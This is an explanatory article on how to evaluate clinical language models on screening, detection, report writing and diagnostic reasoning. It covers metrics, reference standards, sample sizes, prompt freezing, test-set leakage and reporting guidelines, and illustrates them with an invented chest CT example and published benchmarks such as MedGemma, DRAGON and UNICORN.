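# Evaluating clinical language models that screen, detect, report and reason

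## The four tasks and the basic measures

A clinical language model is a large language model used on medical material. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and draft new ones. Some developers train such a model further on clinical notes, reports and exam questions, while others use a general model as it is. Many of these models now accept images too. An image encoder, a separate neural network, turns an X-ray or scan into a series of numerical codes called tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words of the request. Computed tomography (CT) is harder to handle this way because one examination can contain hundreds of cross-sectional slices. Google capped the input to its open model MedGemma 1.5 at 85 slices per request (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical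 Report*, 2026). Nvidia's NV-Reason-CT takes the scan as a three-dimensional block and attaches coordinates to every token so that the language model can track where each one came from (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, *NV-Reason-CT*, 2026).

A multi-task clinical model does several jobs with one set of weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour), and the request determines whether it gives a yes or no, a list of abnormalities, a full report or a diagnosis. Tu, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, point to older software that reads mammograms very well but cannot use the patient's records or explain its answer. Zhou, Adithan and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalist Learner for Multifaceted Medical Image Interpretation*, add that a radiologist with many specialist tools must keep switching between their interfaces, though they support this with a sketch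 of a busy hospital rather than a timing study. Training on one task can also improve results on another. In MedVersa, the model that Zhou and colleagues built, adding image tasks such as outlining organs to the text tasks improved results by 4.1% on average. Speed is a weaker argument for a single model. The one that Xu, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe in *A unified multi-task framework enables interpretable chest radiograph analysis* needed a few seconds per case, about as long as a chain of separate models, and the main saving was in upkeep.

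### The four tasks

| Task | Input | Output | A typical error and its harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | A whole scan, note or patient record, with one question | Yes or no | A wrong "no" sends a patient home untreated; a wrong "yes" leads to needless scans |
| Detection | A scan or note | A list of separate abnormalities or facts, each with its place | One lesion gets follow-up while a second, unlisted one keeps growing |
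| Reporting | A scan, with the reason for the examination | A free-text document | A wrong side or a missing finding reaches a clinician who may never open the images |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Findings, history, test results | Possible diagnoses, next steps and an explanation | A wrong first diagnosis steers tests and treatment away from the real disease |

Developers use "screening" more broadly than public-health doctors do, to mean any yes/no question about a whole case, whether or not the patient has symptoms. Detection also requires locating the finding. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* that a textual finding without a location is hard to verify across hundreds of slices, and a radiologist who cannot verify a finding has to search the scan again.

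In an invented test, a model reads 1,000 chest CT scans. Fifty of the patients have a total of 80 lung nodules (small round spots) that need follow-up. One of the fifty, a 64-year-old former smoker, has a 9 mm nodule with an irregular edge in the right upper lobe and a 7 mm nodule in the left lower lobe. This patient has never had a chest scan before. A later biopsy shows that the larger nodule is cancer.

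The invented model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether the scan contains a nodule that needs follow-up. When asked to mark every such nodule, it marks the one on the right and misses the one on the left. In its report, it describes the right-sided nodule accurately but says the left lung is clear. That is a significant error, meaning one that would change the patient's management or follow-up, because nobody will now check the second nodule. When asked for a diagnosis, the model puts lung cancer first and proposes a PET scan, a sensible next step. In its explanation, it cites the smoking, the irregular edge and the nodule's growth since the previous scan, but there was no previous scan. A test with only the yes/no question would have counted this patient as a complete success.

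### The basic measures

Every measure compares the model's output with the answer given by a reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. Even the best available method can be wrong. The disease itself often cannot be observed with certainty, so a study can establish only how well the test and the standard agree, as *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* explains.

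Prevalence is the share of tested patients who have the condition. In the invented example it is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The model's yes/no answers on the 1,000 scans sort into four boxes:

| | Nodule needing follow-up | No such nodule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 45 true positives | 95 false positives (false alarms) | 140 |
| Model answers "no" | 5 false negatives (missed) | 855 true negatives | 860 |
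| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from these boxes:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags: 45 / 50 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model clears: 855 / 950 = 90%.
- Precision, which doctors know as positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition: 45 / 140 = 32%.
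- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, an average that stays low if either one is low. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives: 90 / (90 + 95 + 5) = 0.47.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is (45 + 855) / 1,000 = 90%. This is below a trivial baseline, the score of a method that ignores the patient. A program that answers "no" to every scan scores 95%, because it is right about all 950 healthy patients. It makes 50 errors where the model makes 100, but it misses all 50 patients with a nodule, while the model misses five. Accuracy counts a missed nodule and a false alarm equally, so at low prevalence the score depends mostly on false alarms.

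F1 reverses the ranking because its formula leaves out true negatives. The always-"no" program has no true positives and scores 0. An always-"yes" program scores 100 / 1,050, or about 0.10, so that is the trivial baseline to beat, and the model's 0.47 is well above it. In *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) strongly recommend F1 over accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the condition. They describe a real product that flags incidental lung embolisms (blood clots in the lung found on scans done for other reasons) with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At a hospital where 3% of scans contain one, the product's accuracy is 95%, but 63% of its alarms are false. Answering "no" every time at that hospital would give 97% accuracy.

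The guidance seems to conflict on whether sensitivity and specificity measured at one hospital will hold at another. Klontzas and colleagues treat the two measures as independent of prevalence, while Bossuyt and colleagues write that they are not fixed properties of a test. Both are right. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the condition, so adding healthy people to the test set leaves it unchanged. But it will drop at a clinic whose patients have smaller nodules, because those are harder to detect.

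The reference standard can change a score much more than that. MedGemma 1.5 reaches an average F1 of 89.5 out of 100 on one test set from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, and 41.5 on another. Radiologists had settled the labels in the first set, and the testers dropped every missing or uncertain one. In the second set, the testers counted missing and uncertain labels as "no". The two sets do not contain the same cases, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Even so, an F1 score is very hard to interpret without a description of the reference standard.

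A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit an observed result. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. In the invented example, sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, but sensitivity is measured on 50 patients and specificity on 950. By Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, the interval for sensitivity runs from 79% to 96% and the interval for specificity from 88% to 92%. The model might therefore miss one in five patients with the condition or one in twenty-five, and 50 patients are too few to determine which. Bossuyt and colleagues ask for such intervals in every study of a diagnostic test.

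### Why the four outputs cannot share one measure

The calculations above assume that every answer fits one of four categories. Screening answers can be sorted this way because the answer key has a yes or no for each patient. But a language model gives its decision in a sentence, so software or a second model has to extract it. *MedJev* (2026) warns that a response with the right finding in an unexpected form can still receive no credit.

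For detection, a tester must first match the model's list to the reference list. For images, the usual rule divides the area that two marks share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. Klontzas and colleagues give 0.1 and 0.5 as typical thresholds, so a mark with a ratio of 0.3 is a hit only under the lower one. Nobody can count the places in a lung where a nodule is absent, so detection has no true negatives, and specificity and accuracy are undefined. Testers count false marks per scan instead. Detection also counts the 80 nodules rather than the 50 patients, so the invented smoker is one success in screening but one hit and one miss in detection.

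A report can be correct in many wordings. "A 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" and "solid lesion, 0.9 cm, near the top of the right lung" describe the same thing with hardly a word in common, but changing "right" to "left" in the first version puts the nodule in the wrong lung. A model can therefore score worse on wording and better on findings, as Med-PaLM M, which Tu and colleagues built at Google, did when it wrote chest X-ray reports. It scored 32.3% on BLEU-1, which counts shared words, against a previous best of 39.5%. On an F1 score over 14 chest findings, it scored 53.6%, against 44.2% from the same earlier work. Tu and colleagues considered automatic text scores insufficient, so they had four radiologists mark every error and omission. The best version of the model averaged 0.25 clinically significant errors per report.

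In diagnostic reasoning, a model can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with the other outputs. In the smoker's case, the diagnosis is right, but one of the three reasons given for it is made up. *OpenMedReason* (2026) therefore includes a benchmark that scores perception, medical knowledge and rationale separately from the final answer. Even when a rationale passes such a check, its plausibility does not establish that it reflects the model's internal computation, as Myronenko and colleagues caution.

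*Metrics reloaded* (2022) is a framework for choosing measures that suit the problem, developed by an international expert group from 2020 to 2022. It sorts image tasks by whether the target is a whole image, an object or a set of pixels. Free text fits none of these categories. A multi-task model therefore gets scores in different units, and averaging them would be meaningless. For example, the model in *Two-Stage Mixture-of-LoRA for Multi-Task Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) has an F1 of 0.79 on detection, a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.85 on diagnosis, a macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for each label) of 0.48 where several labels can apply at once, and a mean absolute error of 17.4 (lower is better) on predicting a number.

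### From MultiMedBench to the models of 2026

Before 2023, developers had few ways to test one medical model on many tasks. The closest suite that Tu and colleagues could find, BenchMD, covered 19 datasets but mostly tested classification. They assembled MultiMedBench, which has 14 tasks from 12 open datasets and more than a million samples. The tasks include answering exam questions, answering questions about images, summarizing radiology reports, writing chest X-ray reports, and classifying skin lesions, mammograms and genetic variants. MultiMedBench has no detection task, meaning one that requires finding and locating each abnormality. Later suites such as MedHELM start from a list of what clinicians do.

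Med-PaLM M performed all 14 tasks with one set of weights and no task-specific customisation. In Tu and colleagues' results, it beat the previous best on 5 of the 12 tasks that allowed a comparison, though they describe it as competitive with or better than the previous best on every task. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it scored 69.7%, against a previous best of 86.5%. For each task, the headline figure is the best result from three model sizes. The largest model produced the MedQA score and the middle one produced the best score on Slake-VQA, a set of questions about radiology images, so no single set of weights achieved all the headline figures.

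Exam scores have since climbed, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* lists 95.1% on MedQA for Gemini 3 Pro, a general Google model. Report-writing scores have risen more slowly. On RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical terms and relations in two reports, the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 26.7% for Med-PaLM M and 34.6% for the later MAIRA-2, but cautions that the test sets differed. A model that does well on exams may still do poorly on reports. Gemini 3 Flash scores 94.3% on MedQA and 7.4% on chest X-ray reports, while the much smaller MedGemma 1.5 scores 69.1% and 27.2%. Some of the general model's lower report score may reflect style, since MedGemma's developers trained it on reports of this kind.

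Detection became one of the tasks after Med-PaLM M. Zhou and colleagues gave MedVersa image modules for detection in 2024, and MedGemma 1.5 draws boxes around findings on chest X-rays with a mean intersection over union of 38%, up from 3% for the previous release. NV-Reason-CT classifies, reports and explains. Its macro F1 on the 18 abnormalities in CT-RATE, a public chest CT collection, is 0.614 when it is asked about them directly and 0.592 when the findings are taken from the reports it writes. HoloCT, which Xie and colleagues published in November 2026 and tested on 346 tasks, also outlines findings in three dimensions. It answers 93.4% of closed questions on CT-RATE correctly. When it must find, describe and outline every abnormality in a chest scan unprompted, its F1 for the findings is 0.278, still higher than the 0.239 of a pipeline of two specialised models.

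Products on the market are less unified. Zhou and colleagues observed in 2024 that most medical AI approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did one or two tasks. Three radiology tools, one each for triage, detection and report drafting, come from different companies. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a2z-Abdo-Triage for 10 findings on abdominal CT (Hall, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, 2026). That month it also cleared DeepHealth's software for detecting and localising abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Aidoc's First Read, which drafts the text of chest X-ray reports, has only a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*,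 2026).

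## Planning the test: uses, patients, reference answers and sample size

The same model can sort a radiologist's reading list, draft that radiologist's reports and label old records for a researcher. A different mistake would harm each of these uses, so testers plan the test one use at a time. They finish the plan before they run the model on a single test patient:

1. Write down each intended use, including who will act on the output.
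2. Turn each use into a claim that a test result could refute.
3. For each claim, fix a primary measure (the score that decides it), a trivial baseline, a comparator and a pass mark.
4. Choose the patients, the reference standard and the sample size.
5. Freeze the prompts, the output formats and the model version.
6. Run the model.

A test needs a claim that its results could refute, and "the model is good at finding nodules" is too vague for that. For the invented chest CT test, a usable claim is that among adults who have a chest CT at this hospital, the model flags at least 85% of patients with a nodule that needs follow-up and clears at least 85% of the others. Those two percentages are the pass mark, the minimum the model must reach on this task whatever it scores on the others. The claim needs both, since a program that answers "yes" to every scan flags every patient with a nodule and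 clears nobody. The testers set pass marks for the other three tasks in the same way. They set all of them before any results exist, because it is easy to find reasons why a known score is good enough.

The comparator is whatever the user would rely on without the model. For the invented test, the plan could look like this:

| Task | Use and user | Primary measure | Trivial baseline | Comparator |
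|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Moves flagged scans up a radiologist's reading list | Sensitivity, with a minimum specificity | "Yes" to every scan, or "no" to every scan | Triage software the hospital already has |
| Detection | Marks nodules for a radiologist to check | Share of the 80 nodules found, with a cap on false marks per scan | An empty list | A specialised nodule detector |
| Reporting | Drafts a report for a radiologist to correct and sign | Significant errors per report | The same normal report for every patient | Radiologists' own reports, graded blind by the same rules |
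| Diagnostic reasoning | Suggests diagnoses and next steps to the referring doctor | Share of patients whose confirmed diagnosis comes first | The commonest diagnosis for every patient | Doctors with the same information |

A stock report that describes clear lungs is correct about nodules for 950 of the 1,000 patients, so the reporting baseline is harder to beat than it looks.

### Matching the measure to the task

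Bosma, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) assembled 28 tasks from 28,824 Dutch medical reports for *The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP*. In each task, a model extracts a label, a number or a phrase from a report, so that researchers can build datasets without reading every report themselves. Bosma and colleagues avoided general text-similarity scores because these can hide whether the clinical facts are right.

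| Kind of answer | DRAGON tasks | Measure | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 10, such as whether a report mentions a lung nodule | AUROC | Needs no cut-off, and guessing scores 0.5 at any prevalence |
| One of several unordered categories | 5, such as the organ a tissue sample came from | Unweighted kappa | Removes the agreement that chance alone would produce |
| One of several ordered categories | 3, such as the task on suspicious prostate lesions | Linearly weighted kappa | A near miss costs less than a wild one |
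| A number | 6, such as the size of a lesion | Percentage-error score with a tolerance | Judges an error against the size of the thing measured |
| Words or phrases in the text | 4, such as names and dates to remove | F1 | Needs no count of true negatives |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In the invented screening test, the model and the reference standard agree on 90% of scans. Chance alone would produce 82.4% agreement, because the model answers "no" on 86% of scans and 95% of patients have no nodule. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824) = 0.43. The always-"no" program agrees with the reference standard on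 95% of scans, but chance would also produce 95% agreement, so its kappa is 0.

Small details of a task can change which metric is suitable. DRAGON uses unweighted kappa for grades of hip arthritis because the reports can also describe an artificial hip or a joint to which the scale does not apply, and these answers have no place in the order from 0 to 4. If the grades were the only possible answers, their order would suggest weighted kappa.

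The measure for numbers worked poorly. Bosma and colleagues fixed thresholds for "good" and "moderate" in advance, and their best model earned those labels on the three lesion-size tasks, with scores between 0.78 and 0.85. Yet it extracted the size to within 1 mm for only 7% to 18% of lesions. *Designing UNICORN* (Stegeman, Philipp and colleagues, 2026) provides a likely explanation. UNICORN, a suite of 20 tasks in radiology, pathology and clinical text, merges those three lesion-size tasks into one, on which a minimal reference method scores 0.758. A score of 0.78 may therefore be barely better than not reading the reports at all. Bosma and colleagues concluded that the thresholds need revision, but a trivial baseline in the original plan would have revealed the problem earlier.

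The intended use can also rule out a metric that is otherwise a reasonable default. AUROC suits DRAGON, where each research team can pick its own cut-off later. But it was rejected by the organisers of a 2026 challenge on early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a gullet condition that doctors monitor for cancer. According to Grand Challenge's *Task & Evaluation*, only about 1 in 100 surveillance cases has early cancer, and AUROC averages over cut-offs that no clinic would use. The organisers instead compare precision at 90% sensitivity, from which an endoscopist can work out what share of alarms will be false.

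Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, tested 44 language models on seven tasks with 1,173 Chinese reports from three hospitals. Three tasks involve finding errors in a report, and two involve assigning a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast findings. Cheng and colleagues chose accuracy for these five tasks because it is easy to interpret and allows direct comparison with doctors, and they added macro-averaged scores because some classes were much more common than others. The last two tasks, judging the response to treatment and recommending follow-up, can have several acceptable answers, so three senior physicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a model or a doctor had written it.

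Accuracy was a debatable choice of measure for BI-RADS. The categories are ordered, but accuracy counts a one-step error the same as a four-step error and doesn't show whether a model overrates or underrates suspicion of cancer. A supplementary analysis found that the models mostly overrated suspicion when they had findings from one type of ultrasound and mostly underrated it when they had findings from several. Since underrating can delay a biopsy, a plan for clinical use would include the direction of error in the primary measure.

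### What the tasks leave out

A test plan can have a good measure for every task and still miss most of what users will do with the model. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes how its developers tried to base their evaluation on actual medical work. They drafted a list of 98 tasks and showed it to 29 clinicians from 14 specialties, who rated its completeness at 4.21 out of 5 and sent 107 comments. The list grew to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories, from diagnostic decisions to billing codes. The clinicians also matched 96.7% of the subcategories to the intended category, which is evidence that the headings are clear but not that the list is complete.

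MedHELM has 37 benchmarks for 121 tasks, so most tasks cannot have a benchmark of their own. Every subcategory has at least one benchmark, but 15 have only one, and the other 22 benchmarks are in seven subcategories. When a subcategory has only one benchmark, its score comes from one dataset and one measure, and adding a second dataset could change it considerably. The developers acknowledge that they cannot draw robust conclusions about these subcategories.

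The same check applies to a small test. The invented plan covers nodules in four ways but includes no pneumonia, fluid around the lungs or blood clots. A drafted report will mention all of these, so either graders must check the whole report or the claim about reporting must be limited to nodules. DRAGON has no task in which the model writes free text, so it can support a claim about extracting facts from reports but not about drafting them.

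### The same patients for every task

Where possible, the testers should run all four tasks on the same patients. The former smoker in the invented test received a correct "yes" but a report with a significant error. If each task had used different patients, the four scores might have been identical, but nobody would have known that the correct "yes" and the dangerous report belonged to one person. Using the same patients also makes scores easier to compare across tasks. UNICORN tests whether models can judge if a nodule is malignant on scans from a Danish screening trial of heavy smokers, made between 2004 and 2010. It tests nodule detection on 83 routine scans from a Dutch hospital, made between 2018 and 2020. Any difference between those two scores could therefore reflect the patients, the scanners and the decade as well as the task.

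Cheng and colleagues used different reports for each task, partly because the error-finding tasks needed reports with errors and the other four needed reports without them. They took 564 faulty reports from the hospitals' quality-control records and dropped the 67 that contained more than one type of error, so that each had a single right answer. All 497 remaining reports contained an error, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm on an error-free report. In a hospital where most reports are error-free, the false-alarm rate could determine whether staff keep using the tool.

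Testers sometimes can't use every patient for every task. Many of the 950 healthy patients will never have a confirmed final diagnosis, and expert grading of 1,000 reports takes a lot of time. The testers can then draw a random subset of the same 1,000 patients for the time-consuming tasks, which keeps the results linked across tasks.

### Where the right answer comes from

Even when tasks share patients, each needs its own reference standard. For a question about cancer, it is usually a biopsy or long follow-up. In UNICORN's malignancy task, a pathologist confirmed every cancer under the microscope, while the benign nodules come only from people without lung cancer who had at least two years of follow-up imaging. For detection, the reference standard is a set of expert markings. Five chest radiologists marked the nodules in UNICORN's 83 scans. For reporting, testers often use a clinician's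 report. UNICORN's one writing task, a short description of a tissue slide, uses the conclusion of the original pathology report as its answer key. Such a key omits whatever the report's author missed or thought too obvious to mention.

Testing diagnostic reasoning requires a confirmed final diagnosis, which can be hard to obtain. Of the 316 BI-RADS cases in the breast ultrasound study, 189 had a biopsy result. For the other 127, senior physicians agreed on a category and at least 12 months of follow-up showed a stable lesion. These standards measure slightly different things, because a biopsy shows whether a lesion is cancer, while a BI-RADS category expresses how suspicious it looked beforehand. A benign biopsy therefore does not prove that the suspicion was wrong.

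Experts also disagree, and errors in the reference standard limit the score that even a perfect model can reach. Suppose that five of the 50 patients on the invented reference list do not have a nodule that needs follow-up. A perfect model answers "no" for all five, so its measured sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90%. The imperfect model in the example has the same score, so sensitivity alone cannot distinguish the two.

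Bosma and colleagues measured this problem after the reports had been labeled. They gave each of 550 reports to two new readers and compared their labels with the originals using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average over 24 tasks was 0.86, but it was 0.33 for the origin of a cancer and 0.56 for the grade of hip arthritis. A model can exceed the agreement between readers, however. The best model reached 0.70 on hip arthritis, above the readers, probably because the new readers lacked the training of the original annotators.

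Testers can reduce the noise by settling disputes with a fixed procedure or by dropping disputed cases. In Cheng and colleagues' study, two senior physicians labelled each faulty report independently, discussed their differences and passed unresolved cases to a third, all before any model ran. UNICORN's organisers instead dropped disputed cases, cutting the nodule detection set from 100 patients to the 83 on whom at least three of five radiologists agreed. Dropping cases produces a cleaner answer key, but it probably removes the harder ones, so every model's score may be too high. Testers can avoid this by keeping the disputed cases and reporting the results on them separately.

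### How many patients

The invented model's measured sensitivity of 90% is above the 85% pass mark, but its interval of 79% to 96% means the true sensitivity could be 80%, which would fail. The plan must therefore specify whether the pass mark applies to the measured value or to the lower end of the interval. Using the lower end is safer but needs more patients.

The usual formula for the number of patients with the condition is n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin on either side. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139 patients with nodules. At 5% prevalence, the testers need about 139 / 0.05 = 2,780 scans to find them, nearly three times the size of the invented test. Halving the margin to 2.5 points requires four times as many patients, about 554, and more than 11,000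 scans. The number also depends on the guess for p. If the true sensitivity is nearer 80%, a margin of 5 points requires 246 patients with nodules.

Testers often add patients already known to have the condition so that they need fewer scans. A set of 278 scans, 139 from patients with nodules and 139 from patients without, would estimate sensitivity and specificity to within about 5 points each. But prevalence in that set is 50%, so precision would come out at 90% instead of the 32% that the hospital would see, and the testers would have to recalculate it for the real prevalence. The added patients also need nodules as small and faint as those in ordinary practice, or the estimated sensitivity will be too high.

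The other tasks need their own sample size calculations. Scores on 80 nodules are less certain if some come from the same patient, because those nodules share the same scanner, the same breathing and often the same appearance. A cell-detection task in UNICORN is a more extreme case, with 400 image regions from only 11 slides. If slides differ much from one another, its effective sample size is closer to 11 than to 400. Rare labels also make scores uncertain. UNICORN's organisers made sure that each diagnosis in the colon report task had at least 20 positive cases, but a model that finds 18 of 20 still has a confidence interval for sensitivity from 70% to 97%.

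Human comparators are usually the smallest group. In the breast ultrasound study, six physicians answered 30 cases per task. A physician who gets 15 of 30 right could have a true accuracy from 33% to 67%, so the comparison can reveal a large gap between physicians and models but not a modest one.

### Freezing the model and guarding the test set

Prompts can change a result as much as the choice of model can. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 52 language models on 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages. With instructions alone, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o tied for first at 44.2 out of 100. With five worked examples in the prompt, Gemini-1.5-Pro led with 55.5. A tester who could still edit the prompts after seeing the scores could choose the winner. Testers therefore use other patients to develop the wording, the examples, the output format and the rule for extracting an answer, and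 finalize them before the test. They also fix the number of runs, because a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. Cheng and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero but ran each case only once, so their study has no estimate of that variation.

Leakage occurs when information about the test patients reaches the model before the test. The simplest way this happens is that one patient's reports end up in both the training and test data. DRAGON's 28,824 reports come from 22,895 patients, and a model trained on one report could recognise the same unusual tumour in another. Bosma and colleagues therefore split the data by patient, not by report. Test data can also leak through the internet, because developers train large models on public text. Wu and colleagues searched the training data of the models they tested and found that most of their test tasks did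 not appear to be there. MedHELM keeps 14 of its 37 datasets private, both to protect patients and to keep the data out of future training.

Even a private test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, all with a true sensitivity of 90%, on the same 50 patients with nodules. If the versions make their errors independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one detects 48 or more, an apparent sensitivity of at least 96%. With six versions the chance is still 51%. The version with the highest score is no more sensitive than the others, so the developer gains nothing by choosing it.

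In UNICORN, developers upload the model to a platform where it runs without internet access on images and reports that they can neither view nor download. They have unlimited attempts to check that it runs on a few awkward cases, which do not count. After that they get at most six scored attempts per task on a validation set: three for the task alone, two as part of a group of related tasks and one as part of all 20. The final test uses a separate set of cases and allows one attempt. With six attempts, a model can score well on the validation set by luck, but that luck does not carry over to new patients.

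This protection has drawbacks. Bosma and colleagues point out that developers could improve their models more effectively if they could see all the development data. Some models are also available only through a company's servers, so a hospital has to send its test reports to that company, and the privacy of the test set then depends on the company's terms.

### What the reporting guidelines require

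Guidelines for publishing clinical AI studies cover much of this plan, but they govern disclosure and set no pass marks. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline*, for studies of large language models in medicine, has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the research design and the task. A study of a model with four kinds of output therefore has to address the task-dependent items for each kind. Under the checklist in *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, a paper's title should specify the task, the target population and the outcome. This is awkward for a paper with seven tasks, but it discourages vague claims of general competence.

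STARD-AI extends the STARD 2015 checklist to AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents it as a minimum set of criteria for diagnostic accuracy studies. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows STARD-AI, the checklist has 40 items, 14 of them new. One item covers the test's intended use and its place in the clinical workflow (*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*). STARD-AI fits screening well and detection reasonably well, but it was not designed for free text.

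The newest general guideline, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), fills some of that gap. Its 44 items, which 54 experts from 16 countries voted on, include sections on prompts and on random variation between runs. Mese and colleagues argue that STARD-AI and similar checklists offer limited coverage of both. REFINE defines testing as a single final evaluation on unseen data, with no design choice informed by its results. By that definition, if a team adjusts a prompt after the first test run, running the model again on the same patients does not count as a second test. Narrower checklists cover single tasks, such as *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* for summarisation (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues). A developer with four tasks may therefore need TRIPOD-LLM or REFINE for the whole study and STARD-AI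 for the yes/no part.

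## Scoring yes/no screening answers

A radiologist who opens a flagged scan needs the probability that the flag is right, which is the positive predictive value, also called precision. Sensitivity is calculated only among patients who have the condition and specificity only among those who don't, so neither gives this probability. The invented model flags 140 patients, of whom 45 have a nodule that needs follow-up, so its positive predictive value is 32%. Negative predictive value is the share of "no" answers that are right, here 855 / 860, or 99.4%. That looks better than it is, because 95% of the patients have no such nodule to begin with. A "no" lowers the chance of one from 5% to 0.6%.

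Both values depend on prevalence, which is why the same model's positive predictive value rises from 32% to 90% in a test set where half the patients have a nodule. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At a clinic where 1% of patients have a nodule, the same model's positive predictive value is 8%, or eleven false alarms for every nodule found. A published predictive value therefore means little unless the paper also gives the prevalence in its test set.

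### Cut-offs and the area under the ROC curve

Suppose the invented model also gives each scan a score between 0 and 1. The tester can then choose the cut-off above which a scan counts as "yes". A lower cut-off finds more nodules and raises more false alarms:

| Cut-off (invented) | Nodule patients flagged, of 50 | Healthy patients flagged, of 950 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 209 | 19% |
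| Middle | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| High | 35 | 19 | 65% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it, the AUROC, is 0.96 in the example, because the nodule patient has the higher score in 45,600 of the 50 × 950 = 47,500 possible pairs of a nodule patient and a healthy one. All three rows of the table are points on the same curve, so the AUROC does not help in choosing between them. It also does not change with prevalence, so a test with a high AUROC can have a low positive predictive value.

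If a tester records only a model's yes or no answers, the ROC curve has a single corner and the area under it is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, 0.90 in the example. The same model would therefore look worse than if the tester had recorded graded scores. Comparing two models fairly by AUROC requires graded scores from both.

### Getting a graded score from a model that answers in words

The most direct source of a score is the probability of the word "yes". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the tester can divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This adds no running cost, but the company that hosts the model has to make the probabilities available. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) had to leave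 out Claude and Gemini because their token probabilities were not available.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes/no questions. The "yes" probability of the best language model, Gemma-4-26B, had an AUROC of 0.75. A text-only version of MedGemma, which received the questions without the radiographs, still reached 0.59 because some findings were more common than others in the question set, so the name of the finding was enough to rank the questions. Its AUROC fell to 0.50 when calculated separately for each finding, where the question was the same for every patient. Tests that cover several conditions should also calculate the AUROC separately for each one, because a model can raise its pooled score by giving higher probabilities to common diseases.

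A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. If the model answers "no" with 90% confidence, the score for a nodule is 10%. But models tend to state the same few high numbers. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma to name the tissue in 10,004 image patches from bowel samples. It gave the same confidence for 96% of them, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. Gemma 3, the general model from which Google developed MedGemma, reached 0.70 with the same prompt. MedGemma's stated confidence became useful when the prompt was restructured. Sinhal and colleagues had chosen the original prompt for its classification score alone, so a tester who needs a graded score should also check the confidence scores before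 settling on a prompt.

Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 on 2,522 US medical licensing questions, comparing the probability of the answer token with the model's stated confidence. The token probability was better at telling right answers from wrong ones for every model, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.87, against 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. By contrast, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports a score based on stated confidence that beat the answer token's probability by 4.7 points of AUROC. The score uses the probabilities behind each digit of the stated number, such as the 9 and the 5 in "95". According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the way researchers set up the comparison can change which score appears better, even when the answers are identical.

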